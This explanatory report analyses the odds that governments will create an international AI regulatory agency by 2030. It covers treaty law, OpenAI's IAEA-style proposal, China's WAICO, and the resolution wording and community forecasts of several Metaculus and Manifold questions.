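# Forecasting whether a new international AI agency will exist by 2030

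## What an international AI agency is and where the proposal came from

An international AI agency is a permanent organisation of states with its own staff and a mandate over artificial intelligence. The idea reached mainstream politics in the spring of 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Since October 2023, forecasters have estimated the chance that governments will create such an agency before 2030.

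The best-known forecasting question concerns a *regulatory* agency, meaning one that can set binding rules, inspect or enforce. Much of the difficulty of creating one comes from these powers, because a government gives up far more by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres than by joining an organisation that only advises it. One new AI organisation, the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), already has a signed founding agreement, but signing is an early step in setting up such a body, and international organisations vary widely in what they can do.

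### How states found an organisation

The International Law Commission, a UN panel of jurists who codify international law, gives a workable definition of an international organisation in its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). Such an organisation has a founding instrument under international law and its own legal personality, so it can hold rights and owe duties separately from its members. Companies and other non-state bodies may join, as long as states belong too. Unlike a state, which has general authority over its own affairs, an international organisation has only the powers its founders give it, so what an AI agency could do would depend on its founding document.

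Most international organisations begin with a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. A treaty takes longer than other routes but is stronger, because states can use it to accept duties that nobody could otherwise impose on them, such as opening a site to inspectors.

States can also found an organisation by resolution, a formal decision of an existing body such as the UN General Assembly or of a conference of states. The International Law Commission notes that the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded this way. Parliaments don't have to ratify a resolution, which can save years. But on most matters the General Assembly can only make recommendations to its members, so an organ it creates has little power to compel them.

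Governments can also declare that they will work together. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create binding obligations. Groupings such as the G7 and the G20 rest on political understandings of this sort. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, counts these groupings as "informal" intergovernmental organisations, but the Commission's definition would exclude them because they have no founding instrument under international law.

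The Commission's definition of an international organisation also excludes bodies that states create under national law. Twenty states founded the Institut du Monde Arabe in Paris, for example, but it doesn't qualify because they founded it under French law. An AI body that governments registered as a Swiss foundation wouldn't qualify either, however many of them funded it.

### The stages of a treaty body

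A treaty body starts as a proposal from a government, an existing organisation or, as with AI, a company. If enough governments take it up, they negotiate a text. Negotiation ends with adoption, the formal act that fixes the wording. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

Signature comes next. When a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it authenticates the text, shows that it is willing to proceed, and accepts a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state agrees to be bound only when it ratifies. The gap between signing and ratifying gives each government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs.

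Then the treaty has to enter into force, which is when it becomes legally binding on the states that have consented. Treaties with many parties commonly require a fixed number of consents. Some also require consent from a particular category of states, or add a waiting period. If an AI treaty required ratification by every state with a leading AI developer, any one of them could hold it up indefinitely. Even uncontroversial treaties can take a long time to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

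In the last stage, the agency starts operating. Its members meet, choose a head, agree on a budget and hire staff. An inspectorate also has to find people who know what to look for.

The United Nations guide describes three shortcuts: treaties that bind on signature alone, memoranda of understanding that need no ratification, and provisional application, under which states start to apply a treaty before it is formally in force. Governments mostly use the lighter forms for technical or routine business. A modest body for sharing AI test results might fit one of them, but an agency with the right to enter private laboratories almost certainly would not.

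This leaves the word "establish" somewhat ambiguous. Governments might sign an agency's treaty in 2028, bring it into force in 2031 and send out the first inspectors in 2033, and any of those years could reasonably count as the year they established it.

### The ladder of powers

Two organisations at the same legal stage can have very different powers. The differences are easier to follow if the powers are ranked by how much freedom of action member states give up.

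| Power | What the organisation does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Gathers evidence and reports on it | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Coordinate | Gives governments a place to align their policies | G20 |
| Set standards | Writes common technical or safety rules | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspect | Checks whether members keep the rules | International Atomic Energy Agency |
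| Enforce | Imposes penalties or restrictions | UN Security Council |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ranks lowest in authority. It assesses climate research for governments and aims to be "never policy-prescriptive", a motto quoted in *International AI Institutions*. Its reports don't require any government to change its laws.

The IAEA, which has operated since 1957, is among the most powerful international agencies because its inspectors visit nuclear sites and compare what states have declared with what is there. It has little power to punish violations. The most it can do about a serious one is report it to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes.

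An AI agency becomes regulatory when its standards become binding, which happens somewhere in the middle of this ladder. An agency that sets only voluntary standards, however detailed, is still a coordinating body.

### The proposal of 2023

On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post about AI systems "dramatically more capable" than artificial general intelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency) for projects to build such systems.

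They proposed one of the stronger forms of agency. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a system was deployed, and set how securely it had to be guarded. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practicable. They also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier AI capability, backed by the new agency. They wanted no licences or audits for projects below the threshold, and thought the agency should keep to existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

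They gave no date beyond "eventually", and they put the agency at the end of a sequence in which companies would first adopt parts of its future rules voluntarily and individual countries would then impose them. A reader could therefore agree with the whole post and still think an agency is unlikely by 2030.

Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in New York that he would look favourably on an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. A typical headline, from Global News, was *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). Guterres was more guarded in the United Nations' transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He stressed that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency. He admired the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" that had some regulatory functions,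 "even if limited". He also said it was not clear exactly what some AI developers meant when they called for regulation.

So the comparison with the IAEA meant rather different things from the start. OpenAI's founders had in mind an authority that could restrict a company's deployment of its own product. Guterres was describing a respected expert institution with a few rules attached, which is much easier to get governments to agree to.

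### What else scholars proposed

Academics soon proposed a wider range of institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance; its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, much as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, along the lines of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

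Only the governance organisation is close to OpenAI's proposal, but monitoring is just a possible part of its role. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring to be highly difficult across major geopolitical divides, although they allowed that the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Their survey of existing efforts in 2023 found that several bodies, including the OECD and the G7, had started building consensus and that two standards organisations had begun work on norms, but it listed nobody monitoring compliance. The controls they found on inputs to AI were export controls on chips, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands apply through their own national laws.

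*International AI Institutions* sorts a larger literature, with 49 proposals for new AI institutions, into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

The first four are roughly in order of increasing powers. Most of the others don't fit that order, since an organisation can run a laboratory or hand out computing time without regulating anybody. This matters for the forecast because governments could found a large, expensive and useful AI organisation before 2030 that nobody would call a regulator.

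The same review warns against using old organisations as a guide to what is feasible now. States have increasingly preferred to stretch existing rules or adapt existing institutions, and US policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* said the search for a single institutional solution had already faded. It predicted a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with no one in charge, and judged that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. This is a good reason to lower the odds of a single powerful agency, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments will found anything new, because the paper also says some functions may need entirely new institutions.

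### How a forecasting question works

Metaculus is a website where anyone with an account can forecast future events. A typical question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, and each user answers with a probability, which they can revise until the question closes. Metaculus scores users on the accuracy of their forecasts. It differs from a prediction market, where users trade contracts and the price serves as the forecast.

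The site combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, which is their median with more weight on recent ones. In the site's own example, three people forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent, and the community prediction is 60 percent. When the person at 60 withdraws, it drops to 50 percent, which neither remaining person forecast. The spread of forecasts therefore deserves as much attention as the community prediction. The usual measure of spread is the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and contains the middle half of the forecasts.

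Metaculus also hosts conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is assuming another happens. If the assumed event never happens, the site annuls the forecast and does not score it.

A forecasting question is settled by its resolution criteria, the written conditions for a yes or a no. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and they override any conflicting background text. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* says writers should aim to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to tell definitively whether the conditions had come about. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because it does not define decline. A question about an agency "like" the IAEA has a similar problem unless its criteria specify how the agency must resemble the IAEA. Administrators can resolve a question as ambiguous if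 the facts are unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them.

Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative…* (2023) asks whether governments will have established an international agency to oversee transformative AI before 2030. "Transformative" AI usually means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Around the end of 2024, the community prediction from 69 forecasters was 50 percent, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 20 to 65 percent. The question opened on 8 October 2023 and closes on 31 December 2029.

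## Which bodies would count under the wording of the questions

Three forecasting questions concern a new international AI body, and a body that satisfied one could easily fail the other two. The best-known question depends mainly on the body's powers. The second depends on which countries take part, and the third on when the body gains legal force and what newspapers compare it to. WAICO, the China-led organisation, now has 38 founding members and one ratification. It has some of the features each question requires, but it probably doesn't satisfy any of them yet.

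### The IAEA question

The Metaculus question with the 50 percent community prediction is about "an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA" to oversee "transformative AI systems". The agency counts only if governments establish it before 2030, and Metaculus plans to settle the question on 1 January 2030.

The strictest requirement in the title is that the agency be "regulatory", which excludes a body that only advises or trains, however big its budget. Its mandate also has to cover very powerful systems, so a body that regulated only facial recognition would not count. Transformative AI doesn't have to exist yet, because governments could set up the agency in advance.

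The title sets no minimum number of member states and does not require the United States or China to belong. A joint US-Chinese inspection commission might count, and so might an agency of twenty small countries, even though its members would have very little transformative AI to oversee.

"Like IAEA" is vaguer still. The IAEA carries out inspections, but it also helps its members use nuclear technology in power, medicine and farming. A forecaster thinking of the inspections will expect much more of an AI agency than one thinking of the technical aid. Someone could even take the phrase to describe only the IAEA's legal form, a treaty organisation with its own staff, independent of any one government.

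The word "established" is also ambiguous, because the title doesn't specify which stage of a treaty body's creation counts. It is unclear whether giving inspection powers to an existing organisation would count. The world would then have an AI regulator, but strictly speaking governments would not have established an agency.

Fine print can settle any of these points, for example with a clause that sets a minimum membership or defines "like".

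### The G7 question

A second question on Metaculus, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be…*, requires "participation from at least three G7 countries". The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

This question doesn't require the organisation to have any regulatory power. A joint laboratory that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and published the results would count. That makes the question easier to satisfy than the IAEA one, but its conditions on membership and purpose are stricter. The organisation has to be new, so an existing one with a wider mandate would not count, and it has to focus on safety. Metaculus lists US opposition to international oversight as a factor in the odds, but the wording doesn't require the United States to be a member, and Britain, France and Canada would be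 enough.

Two of the terms are vague. "Participation" could mean full membership or something weaker, such as an observer's seat, a financial contribution or staff on loan. "Focused on AI safety" clearly describes an organisation that works only on preventing accidents and misuse, but many government AI initiatives combine safety with economic development, and the title doesn't specify how much of the work must concern safety.

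The question was already open in early September 2025, when Metaculus based a short side question on it, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11…* (2025). China had proposed WAICO only weeks earlier. The G7 condition may be meant to exclude an organisation made up solely of China's partners, though this is a guess.

### The Manifold market

Manifold is a prediction market site where people bet with play money. The author of its market *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30*, 2027, wrote out the conditions in detail:

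- The body, "modeled after the IAEA", comes into legal force before 31 May 2027.
- At least two authoritative news sources, such as the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, support the judgement that it has come into force.
- More than one such source describes the body as similar to the IAEA, in an article that appears on or after the day the first member state ratifies.

The members do not have to include the United States, China or any other country with a lot of computing power. The author says the market is not about how effective the body would be "in its infancy". It is enough for some newspapers to liken the body to the IAEA, even if others call the comparison wrong.

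Two deadlines in the market's text read 31 May 2023, almost certainly a mistake for 2027. The market links to a Reuters story of 12 June 2023, so it was created after those dates, and a literal reading would have made a yes impossible from the start. The closing date is based on an analogy with the IAEA, which came into force less than four years after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The market closes four years after an open letter on AI safety of 30 May 2023.

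These conditions make the result depend heavily on how journalists describe the body, because they don't directly test what it can do. A weak organisation could count if two newspapers called it an IAEA for AI, while a real inspectorate could be excluded because the same newspapers compared it to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The market is much clearer than the Metaculus titles about the legal stage an agency must reach. A signed treaty isn't enough, but an agency whose treaty was in force would count even if it had not yet hired anyone.

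### "By 2030" and "before 2030"

"Before 2030" means no later than 31 December 2029. "By 2030" can mean the same thing, but people also use it to mean "by the end of 2030", a year later. An agency established in June 2030 would meet that later deadline but miss the Metaculus one.

In early December 2026, about 37 months remain until the end of 2029 and about 49 until the end of 2030. Governments therefore have roughly a third more time under the looser reading. By December 2028, they would have almost twice as much time as under the stricter one. The extra year would especially help a treaty body that still needs ratifications.

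The other two deadlines are closer, with about 25 months left for the G7 question and less than six for the Manifold market. A government starting from scratch would have to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty by the end of May to meet the Manifold conditions, so in practice only an organisation that is already well advanced, most obviously WAICO, could meet them.

### How China founded WAICO

The Chinese government proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In early descriptions, the organisation had a fairly strong role in setting standards. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation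 Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance…*. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025) described a plan to align countries' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards while respecting each country's policy choices. Chinese officials stressed that the UN would remain the "main channel" for governing AI.

Chinese president Xi Jinping promoted the plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization on 1 November 2025 at a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In June 2026, officials in Beijing announced that they were speeding up preparations, but no country had yet formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

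On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial…* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, pointed out that WAICO is not part of the UN system.

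The fullest list of members is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Of the 29 original signatories, it lists thirteen under Asia, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia. Ten are from Africa, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The other six are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia.

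Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the…* (2026) records that eight more states signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. This brought the total to 37. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which does not name the latest one.

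The list of 37 includes no G7 country and no member of the European Union. India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are also missing, as is Thailand, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts by analysts for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), noted that "no major Western democracy" had signed. China is the only listed member with companies near the frontier of AI. The United States isn't a member, so even if WAICO had inspectors, they would have no right to enter an American laboratory.

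### What WAICO is meant to do

WAICO's main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers, and it can create subsidiary bodies and working groups as needed. The leadership was still undecided when SESEC described the agreement.

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: helping countries build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and access to technology; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, partly by supporting open-source software; and supporting the UN, including its development goals. The guidelines that Ma promised in 2025 are not among these priorities. However, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, includes harmonising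 technical standards and making different countries' systems compatible among WAICO's main functions.

Specialists disagree about how much influence this will bring. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), collected several opinions. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO could make China's approach to governing AI seem normal. He argues that organisations that train officials, convene governments and set technical standards gradually shape what counts as good practice, even if they never issue a binding rule.

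Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks WAICO seems mostly to bring together AI projects that China was already running with individual developing countries, and that it might be a mistake to start by treating it as a norm-setting body. She adds that little is known about how it will operate or who will pay for it.

Blablová's reading fits the concrete promises better. When Xi opened the conference on 17 July, he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. He also promised centres for AI cooperation with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. China made these commitments itself and could have done so without a new organisation. Caster may still be right about the long run, but the influence he describes would not make WAICO a regulator.

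### Ratification and entry into force

In November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement, making China the first founding member to do so. EconoTimes called this an approval, while Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial de…* (2026), a Brazilian news report, called it a ratification. Preparations for full operation were continuing.

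The most important missing figure is the number of ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. It does not appear in the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing, SESEC's summary of the agreement or EconoTimes's report. If a few are enough, China's closest partners could bring WAICO into legal existence within months. If the agreement requires a majority of the 38 founders, another nineteen would have to follow China, and some of their legislatures will be slow to ratify.

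Whether WAICO already exists is therefore open to argument. On 17 July, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that it had been created. Xinhua had good reason to celebrate, but legally the signatories have only agreed on a text, and most have not yet consented to be bound by it. Anyone forecasting a body's "establishment" can expect headlines like this on the day of the signing, perhaps years before the body can do anything.

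### Four bodies against the three questions

The table compares WAICO with three other kinds of organisation that governments might found. An advisory panel gathers scientific evidence for governments, as a new UN panel does. In a network of national AI institutes, the institutes that test AI for their own governments share methods and results. A full inspectorate would have binding rules and the right to check whether companies and states obey them.

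| Body | IAEA question (before 2030) | G7 question (before 2029) | Manifold market (by 30 May 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Doubtful, probably no | No with its present members | Doubtful, probably no |
| Advisory panel | No | Doubtful, probably no | No |
| Network of national institutes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Full inspectorate | Yes, but the date could be in dispute | Yes, if new, focused on safety and with three G7 countries | Yes, if in force in time and likened to the IAEA |

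Since WAICO was signed, there has been no known ruling on whether it counts under any of the three questions. Metaculus still showed a live forecast on the G7 question on 19 July 2026, three days after the signing ceremony. That is weak evidence of how Metaculus would judge WAICO on the question's other criteria, because the absence of G7 members was enough to keep the question open.

### Whether WAICO counts

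WAICO arguably counts under the IAEA question because it is a treaty organisation with a secretariat, a worldwide membership policy and a stated aim of keeping AI development safe. It also resembles the half of the IAEA that spreads a powerful technology to countries that lack it. WAICO could grow into the kind of expert institution Guterres had in mind in 2023. Its Council can set up new bodies, so it might not need another treaty to create a committee that writes technical standards.

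The case against counting WAICO is much stronger. SESEC and RCC list no power to bind, inspect or punish members among its functions. SESEC also notes that the organisation upholds respect for national sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with inspections. Graylin and colleagues describe it as a project for infrastructure and capacity building. Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai wanted an international standard for evaluating AI safety, along the lines of the IAEA and possibly linked to the UN. He reports this as a separate opening for cooperation, even though WAICO was the main institutional news at the conference, so they probably did not think WAICO already filled that role.

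A question writer who read "regulatory" strictly would therefore answer no, even after WAICO enters into force. The answer could change if the Council adopted standards that members had to follow and assigned someone to check compliance. Even then, WAICO's oversight of transformative AI would be debatable, because most of the companies trying to build it would be outside WAICO's authority.

The G7 question requires three G7 participants, and WAICO has none among its 37 listed members. The unlisted 38th member could add at most one. WAICO could realistically meet the requirement only through observers. If Canada, France and Italy took observer seats before 2029, a generous reader could count them as participants. Graylin favours this sort of engagement with WAICO and suggested watching whether any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would seek observer status.

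Even then, WAICO would have to be "focused on AI safety", and there is some evidence that it is. Its founding agreement aims for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi's speech at the conference also dwelt on safety, and a leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, that the remarks "could have been written by me". Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

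But capacity building comes first among WAICO's priorities, and listing safety as a goal in an opening article does not make it a focus. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Graylin found that Chinese regulators use it mainly for information security and content control, and pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control. A Metaculus administrator would probably take it to mean those last two dangers. WAICO should fail the G7 question on both membership and focus.

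WAICO has a better chance of counting on the Manifold market than its powers would suggest, because the market's rules don't consider who its members are or whether it is effective. The condition on legal force is met if enough states ratify by the end of May 2027 and two authoritative newspapers report it. The condition on similarity then requires only a couple of articles that call WAICO "like" the IAEA, even if other articles disagree. These articles count only from China's ratification in November onward, so those from the week of the signing, when no state had ratified, are too early.

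The market will probably still resolve no. Less than six months remain, only one ratification is known, and the number required is unknown. Observers have also mostly compared WAICO to something other than the IAEA. SESEC likens it to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum linked to the OECD, and to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. A journalist describing WAICO in one phrase would have little reason to choose the IAEA, which is best known for inspections. The market's opening condition is that the body be modelled on the IAEA, which suggests that its author did not intend a passing comparison in two articles to be enough. However, the wording doesn't quite rule out a yes on that basis, and traders who bet on a question's intent sometimes lose when it is resolved literally.

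### Panels, networks and inspectorates

An advisory panel does not count under the IAEA question because it regulates nothing. If governments create it by resolution, it does not count under the Manifold market either, because the period for press comparisons begins only at ratification and a resolution is not ratified. The same goes for a network that national institutes form by informal agreement.

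Scientific panels are harder to judge under the G7 question. A new panel that concentrated on the dangers of AI and included experts from most G7 countries might, in ordinary speech, be called an international organisation with G7 participation. But a panel inside the UN is part of an existing organisation, and scientists on such panels usually serve as individuals, so a Canadian member doesn't mean that Canada takes part. A panel with a broad remit would also spend much of its time on the economic benefits of AI rather than its dangers. A no seems more likely, unless governments founded the panel as a separate body and sent their own representatives.

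A network of national institutes comes closer. The institutes belong to governments, so if the British, Japanese and Canadian ones joined, there would be little doubt about participation. Safety testing could be their main business. It is less clear that a network would count as an "organization". One that consists of regular meetings and a shared website has no legal personality, and lawyers would not call it an international organisation. Forecasters aren't bound by the lawyers' definition, though, and many would accept a network with a permanent secretariat, a budget and a director as an organisation. The body would also have to be new, so a network that existed before the question opened would need to become recognisably different in more than name.

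For a full inspectorate, the uncertainty is about when it would count. Suppose that governments sign a treaty in 2028 and it is still short of ratifications at the end of 2029. One could answer yes to the IAEA question because the governments have agreed on the agency's powers, founded it on paper and perhaps appointed a preparatory staff. News reports will say that they have established it, as happened with WAICO. One could also answer no, because the agency can't yet oversee anything and the treaty may never get enough ratifications to take effect. The second reading suits a question about oversight better. Still, one forecaster could estimate the chance of a signing and another the chance of working inspectors, with both believing that they are answering the same question.

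The three questions can also give opposite results for bodies that the same governments create. If Britain, Japan and Canada founded a joint safety-testing organisation in 2028, with no power to regulate, the G7 question would resolve yes and the IAEA question would remain open. If they instead founded an inspectorate in mid-2029, the IAEA question would resolve yes, several months after the G7 question had resolved no.

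## What forecasting communities, markets and surveyed experts estimate

The forecast on the IAEA question has stayed close to even odds in the available readings. Metaculus showed 50 percent with 69 forecasters around the end of 2024, and 47 percent with 87 forecasters on 4 June 2026, according to the list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*

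Even that small fall may be noise. Another copy of the list from the same day, shown beside the Metaculus question *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, puts the probability of an agency at 42 percent, with 86 forecasters. Between the two copies, one forecaster joined, a few others may have revised their forecasts, and the prediction rose five points. That is more than the whole change since 2024, so "somewhere in the forties" describes the forecast better than either figure.

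A separate version of the question on Metaculus produced a lower estimate. In December 2024, its six forecasters gave the agency a 30 percent chance and guessed that the crowd's median would be 40 percent.

All of these forecasts predate the signing of WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. They may reflect an expectation that China would get the agreement for its organisation signed, but not the signing itself.

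### How Metaculus computes the number

According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the community prediction is a weighted median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n.

Of the 87 forecasts, the newest has nearly 6 percent of the weight, about five times an equal share. The newest eleven have roughly half the weight, and the oldest forty together have about 3 percent. The 47 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the latest dozen or so forecasts.

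By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast that isn't updated for a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is about seven and a half months for the IAEA question. The displayed count of 87 forecasters may still include people whose forecasts have been withdrawn, in which case the estimate is based on fewer people. If it were based on only 40, the newest seven would have half of the weight. Metaculus excludes bots from the calculation unless a question's page indicates otherwise.

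These rules suit a question on which news arrives every week, because they keep outdated forecasts from skewing the result. But when news is rare and few people forecast, one person who has just read a headline can outweigh several who studied the question a year earlier.

Metaculus has a good record overall. On questions that resolved in 2021, its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. But we can learn little about a single forecast near 50 percent from a good average. A forecast of 47 percent on the IAEA question will score about 0.28 if the question resolves yes and 0.22 if it resolves no, and neither score would show whether 47 percent was a sensible estimate.

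### What a forecast of 50 percent can mean

A median forecast of 50 percent can reflect either ignorance or disagreement. Ten people who know nothing about treaties might all answer 50 percent. Ten well-informed people might split evenly between 10 and 90 percent because they disagree about what the evidence shows or what the question means, and their median would also be around 50.

Forecasters disagreed on the IAEA question, so the median of 50 percent does not reflect a shared view that the chances were even. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 20 to 65 percent. The lower quartile was 30 points below the median and the upper quartile only 15 points above it, so the sceptics were further from the median than the optimists were.

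Part of the split could come from the wording. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10 percent chance of a real inspectorate before 2030, and a further 50 percent chance of something softer, such as an organisation that writes technical standards its members promise to follow. The one who reads "regulatory" strictly answers 10 percent, while the one who reads it generously answers 60. Because they differ only over what the word means, it would take a clarification from Metaculus, rather than news from Washington or Beijing, to bring their answers together.

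Some forecasters may also be near 50 percent because they have no view. Metaculus' Baseline score compares each forecast with an impartial baseline, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no question, so someone unsure whether WAICO would count can answer 50 percent and neither gain nor lose points, however the question turns out.

Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart, because forecasters have barely discussed the question. By June 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened, it had three comments. A question about a US-China treaty to limit artificial general intelligence had 21.

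### The G7 question

The Metaculus forecast on a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members has swung more widely. It was 46.4 percent with 34 forecasters in early September 2025, 40 percent with 44 forecasters in October, and 49 percent with 90 forecasters by 4 June 2026. The October figure comes from the page of another Metaculus question, RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023).

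A copy of Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* stored in July 2026 shows 35 percent, but that forecast is probably older than the 49 percent in the June copy. The July copy lists 86 forecasters, four fewer than the June copy, and the count can't fall if it includes everyone who has ever answered. The likely order of the forecasts is therefore 46, 40, 35 and 49 percent, a decline followed by a sharp recovery. The July storage date is not evidence that forecasters lost confidence after WAICO's signing, or even that they knew about it.

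No obvious event explains the recovery. It coincided with the arrival of four new forecasters, and given how the forecasts are weighted, a few recent answers could account for all of it. A short side question from September 2025 suggests how much attention the number itself gets. In it, 84 forecasters, including bots, estimated whether a prediction made by 34 people would be above 52 percent eight days later, and it ended up at or below that level.

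Metaculus also lists "key factors" for the G7 question, which are short arguments labelled by whether they raise or lower the odds. Possible US resistance to AI safety agreements and opposition to regulation from David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump made his adviser on AI, are listed as lowering the odds. The prospect of an AI disaster is listed as raising them. Another entry about US opposition to international oversight is labelled "increases likelihood". That may be a mistake, but it could also be right, because Britain, France, Canada and Japan would have more reason to found something of their own if they no longer expected the US to cooperate.

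In June 2026, the forecasts for the G7 question and the IAEA question were within two percentage points of each other. A G7 body needs no regulatory powers, which should make it much more likely, but it needs three particular kinds of member and there is one year less for it to be created. Both forecasts came from small crowds, and their closeness is probably a coincidence.

### A treaty between the United States and China

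Forecasters are far more doubtful about a treaty that binds both leading AI powers. Metaculus has two nearly identical questions, one on whether the United States and China will be *party* to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and one on whether both will have *signed* such a treaty. Signing comes earlier and commits a state to less, so the probability of signing should be at least as high.

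The estimates for the first question come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and an earlier copy of that page. The first estimate for the second question comes from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* listed both questions side by side in autumn 2025.

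| Question | Date of reading | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% | not shown |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | not shown |
| Party to a treaty | Autumn 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown | 22 |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Signed a treaty | Autumn 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
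| Signed a treaty (probably) | June 2026 | 12% | 36% | 45% | 31 |

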